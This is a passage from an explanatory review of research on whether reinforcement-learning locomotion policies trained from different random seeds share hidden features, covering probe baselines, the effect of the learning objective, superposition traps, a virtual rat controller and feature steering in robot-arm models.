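A linear probe would therefore recover body tilt perfectly in every seed before training. With ReLU or tanh units, the probe recovers tilt only approximately, but a wide random layer still preserves most of the information. Finding tilt in 100 out of 100 trained policies would not show that they had learned anything in common.

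Foot contact is a better candidate because HalfCheetah has no contact sensor. The height of a foot depends on the height and tilt of the body and on sines and cosines of the joint angles, so a linear probe on the raw inputs should predict contact only roughly. An untrained hidden layer may do better, because its units compute many different nonlinear functions of the inputs, which a probe can combine. Suppose a probe scores 0.6 on the inputs, 0.8 on an untrained layer and 0.9 on a trained one. Only the 0.1 gain over the untrained layer would come from training. If trained networks from many seeds all showed this gain, it would be evidence for a shared learned feature.

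Researchers should also check whether a policy needs a given variable. Raffin and colleagues' oscillators drove HalfCheetah without measuring its tilt, and Yu, Yang and colleagues' A1 robot trotted well without access to its rotation speed. On flat ground, a competent policy may need to track only a few variables. A direct test is to scramble one variable at a time in many policies and see which policies fall.

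| Variable | Where it is useful | What its recurrence across seeds would show |
|---|---|---|
| Body tilt | Most gaits; already an input | Mainly that hidden layers preserve their inputs |
| Foot contact | Most gaits; not an input for HalfCheetah | A shared learned feature, if trained networks beat untrained ones |
| Gait phase | Any rhythmic gait | A shared feature, if the networks' signals also match on states from other gaits |
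| Diagonal-pair signal | Trot | That policies with the same gait share a feature |

Probes for gait-specific variables also need the untrained baseline, because a probe could recover the diagonal-pair signal from an untrained network, or from a pacing policy on trotting states. Researchers would have to show that trotting policies use the signal, for example by removing it from the hidden layer and checking whether this disrupts leg timing. If it did so in some trotting policies but not others, the features would depend on the seed even within one gait.

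### How the learning objective shapes features

Two networks can perform equally well and still organize their features differently because they learned with different algorithms. Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026), in *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, trained two networks to find the goal in a maze, one with deep Q-learning (DQN), which learns to predict the return of each action, and one with PPO, which adjusts the probabilities of actions directly. The networks received the same images and had the same layers up to the output, and both solved the maze.

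The team then checked which places in the maze produced similar hidden activity. They considered two kinds of pairs:

- Places with the same best action, such as two corridors where the agent should go left.
- Places that play the same role in the task once the actions are relabeled. For example, one place may be just below the goal and another just to its left. The agent has to go up from one and right from the other, but both are one step from the reward.

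The DQN network represented places similarly when they had the same role, while the PPO network did so when they had the same best action. Only 5% of the pairs of places with the same best action also had the same role, so overlap between the two kinds of pairs does not explain the PPO result.

Another difference is that DQN reuses stored experience, while PPO learns from what the current policy has just done. Halvagal and colleagues therefore trained another network with deep SARSA, which predicts returns as DQN does but learns from fresh experience. In a smaller maze, its features resembled DQN's, which suggests that the objective matters more than the source of the data.

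With so few networks, the choice of seed could explain any single contrast. It is less likely to explain the overall pattern, because similar differences appeared in the smaller maze, in the pole-balancing task CartPole and in the video game Pong. In CartPole, though, both networks grouped states by action, and they differed only in that DQN also represented mirror-image states similarly.

The finding is consistent with universality among networks trained in the same way, but it limits how far that universality might extend. A study that compared a trotting PPO policy with a pacing DQN policy could mistake an effect of the algorithm for an effect of the gait. TD3's features are harder to predict, but they might look more like PPO's, because its policy network only has to produce actions while separate networks predict the returns. Halvagal and colleagues leave HalfCheetah and Ant to future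 work.

The answer can also depend on how we measure agreement. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that the training procedure and the objective determine which kinds of similarity recur across independent runs. In one simplified model, they prove that networks with different objectives agree on which inputs are closer together but disagree on how far apart they are. If three distances are 1, 2 and 3 in one network and 1, 4 and 9 in another, the nearest neighbors will match perfectly, but CKA may be below 1.

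Experiments confirmed the theory's main predictions in simplified models, but several predictions failed in trained networks that did not meet the theory's assumptions. The theory is therefore not yet a reliable guide to robot policies, though it gives researchers a reason to report more than one measure of similarity when they compare seeds.

### When behavior and features reinforce each other

An agent's early behavior can also influence its features, which can then make it keep behaving the same way. *Self-Confirming Superposition Traps in Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes this effect in a task with two options, S and E. After the agent chooses, two of three quantities become active, and its network must output their values. The network has only two dimensions for the three quantities, so the representations of at least two must overlap.

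Overlap does harm only when the overlapping quantities are active together. Quantities 1 and 2 never occur together after S, and quantities 2 and 3 never occur together after E. Let p be the probability that the agent chooses E, and let gᵢⱼ be the overlap between quantities i and j, from 0 for perpendicular directions to 1 for the same direction. Apart from noise, training the features minimizes

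L = p × g₁₂ + g₁₃ + (1 − p) × g₂₃

For an agent that always chooses S, p is 0, and the best solution gives quantities 1 and 2 the same direction. This causes no error, because the agent never encounters them together. Suppose that E returns 0.5 more than S before errors. With these features, S returns 0 and E returns 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, because the overlap causes an error of 1. The agent therefore does better by avoiding E, even though E would return 0.5 once the features had adapted.

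With these payoffs, an agent that starts by choosing E less than 38% of the time always ends up with S, and one that starts at 50% or more always ends up with E. Both kinds of agent improve throughout training and have the best possible features for their own experience.

An agent that settled on S cannot tell quantities 1 and 2 apart when both are active, and an agent that settled on E has the same problem with 2 and 3. If all three quantities vary independently, the CKA between the two agents' features is 0.6.

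Shi and colleagues then tested the idea with neural networks trained by PPO. Agents that initially preferred different actions came to differ in which features interfered with one another. On average, the two options ranked in opposite order for the two kinds of agent, and their final policies differed accordingly.

This is the most direct evidence so far that differences in behavior and in features can arise together. But the researchers chose the initial preferences deliberately, so the experiment does not show how often changing the seed would have this effect. A seed could create such a preference by chance, as in the example of a policy that drifts toward one of two equally good gaits.

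The mechanism may also be rarer in locomotion. In the simplest version of the theory, a trap requires more features than dimensions. The last hidden layer of the Spot policies had 256 dimensions, and on flat ground the average effective rank of its activity was only between 35 and 75. The networks seem to have had more dimensions than they needed, although features can still overlap in that case. A trap would be more likely in small networks or on demanding terrain.

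When Shi and colleagues gave agents access to training states they had neglected, interference decreased and returns improved. The theory suggests a similar experiment for gaits, in which some of a trotting robot's training episodes would start in the middle of a pace, and some of a pacing robot's in the middle of a trot. If this made the two policies' features more alike, part of the original difference must have come from the states each policy visited.

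### A virtual rat and steerable robot arms

Research on virtual animals has compared networks with brains. *A latent control model for realistic rodent motion* (2026) summarizes the earlier work. Merel and colleagues trained a virtual rat with reinforcement learning, and it solved its tasks but moved unnaturally. Aldarondo and colleagues instead trained a controller to imitate real rats' movements. They found that its internal representations matched activity in the rats' motor cortex and dorsolateral striatum, two brain regions that help control movement.

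The controller learned to reproduce the rats' movements, so some resemblance between the network and the rats' brains is to be expected. The match is evidence of shared features only to the extent that the network predicts the brain recordings better than the movements alone do. Such features would be a striking case of universality, but the match does not show that controllers from different seeds resemble one another.

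The 2026 model also shows that shared parts can produce varied behavior. A fixed network, the decoder, turns an internal code supplied by other networks into joint torques. The virtual rat tended to continue what it was already doing when the codes came from one source, but switched between behaviors much more when they came from another.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (Häon, Stocking and colleagues, 2025) tested hidden features in models that control robot arms by changing those features, which none of the locomotion studies above did. The models take camera images and written instructions and output robot actions. The team identified neurons related to words such as "fast" and "slow" and fixed their activity at chosen levels. In simulation, fixing the "fast" neurons made the arm move 28% farther on average than fixing the "slow" ones.

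The method worked on two models, OpenVLA in simulation and a version of π0 on a real arm. Both started as models trained on images and text, and the concept of speed probably came from that training. A locomotion policy trained from random weights has no such shared starting point, so its features can vary more with the seed.

### The missing comparison

The table lists how many independently trained networks each study examined.

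| Study | Body or task | Training | What the researchers measured | Networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yasui and colleagues | HalfCheetah | TD3 | Visited states and actions | 1 |
| Tommaselli and colleagues | Spot | PPO | Effective rank in swing and stance | 30, with 5 seeds per network size |
| Pan and colleagues | Humanoid and Go1 | PPO with reconstruction | Linear probes at three layers | 1 per robot |
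| Halvagal and colleagues | Maze | DQN and PPO | Similarity of hidden activity between places | 1 per algorithm in the main test |
| Shi and colleagues (*Self-Confirming Superposition Traps*) | Two-option task | PPO | Interference between features | Agents started toward each option |
| Häon and colleagues | Robot arms | Imitation | Effect of fixing neurons | 2 published models |

None of these studies matches hidden features between locomotion policies that differ only in seed, so they do not show whether such policies share features. The closest evidence is that the same rank pattern appeared in every SimBa run among the 30 Spot policies.

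Training 40 Spot policies would take about 45 hours of GPU time, so compute is not a major obstacle. This estimate is based on the runs for Tommaselli and colleagues' swing-stance and extra-training comparisons, which took about 61 GPU hours for 55 policies. The team has published its training code. It is less certain that 40 policies would include enough examples of two different gaits, because the study did not classify its policies by gait.
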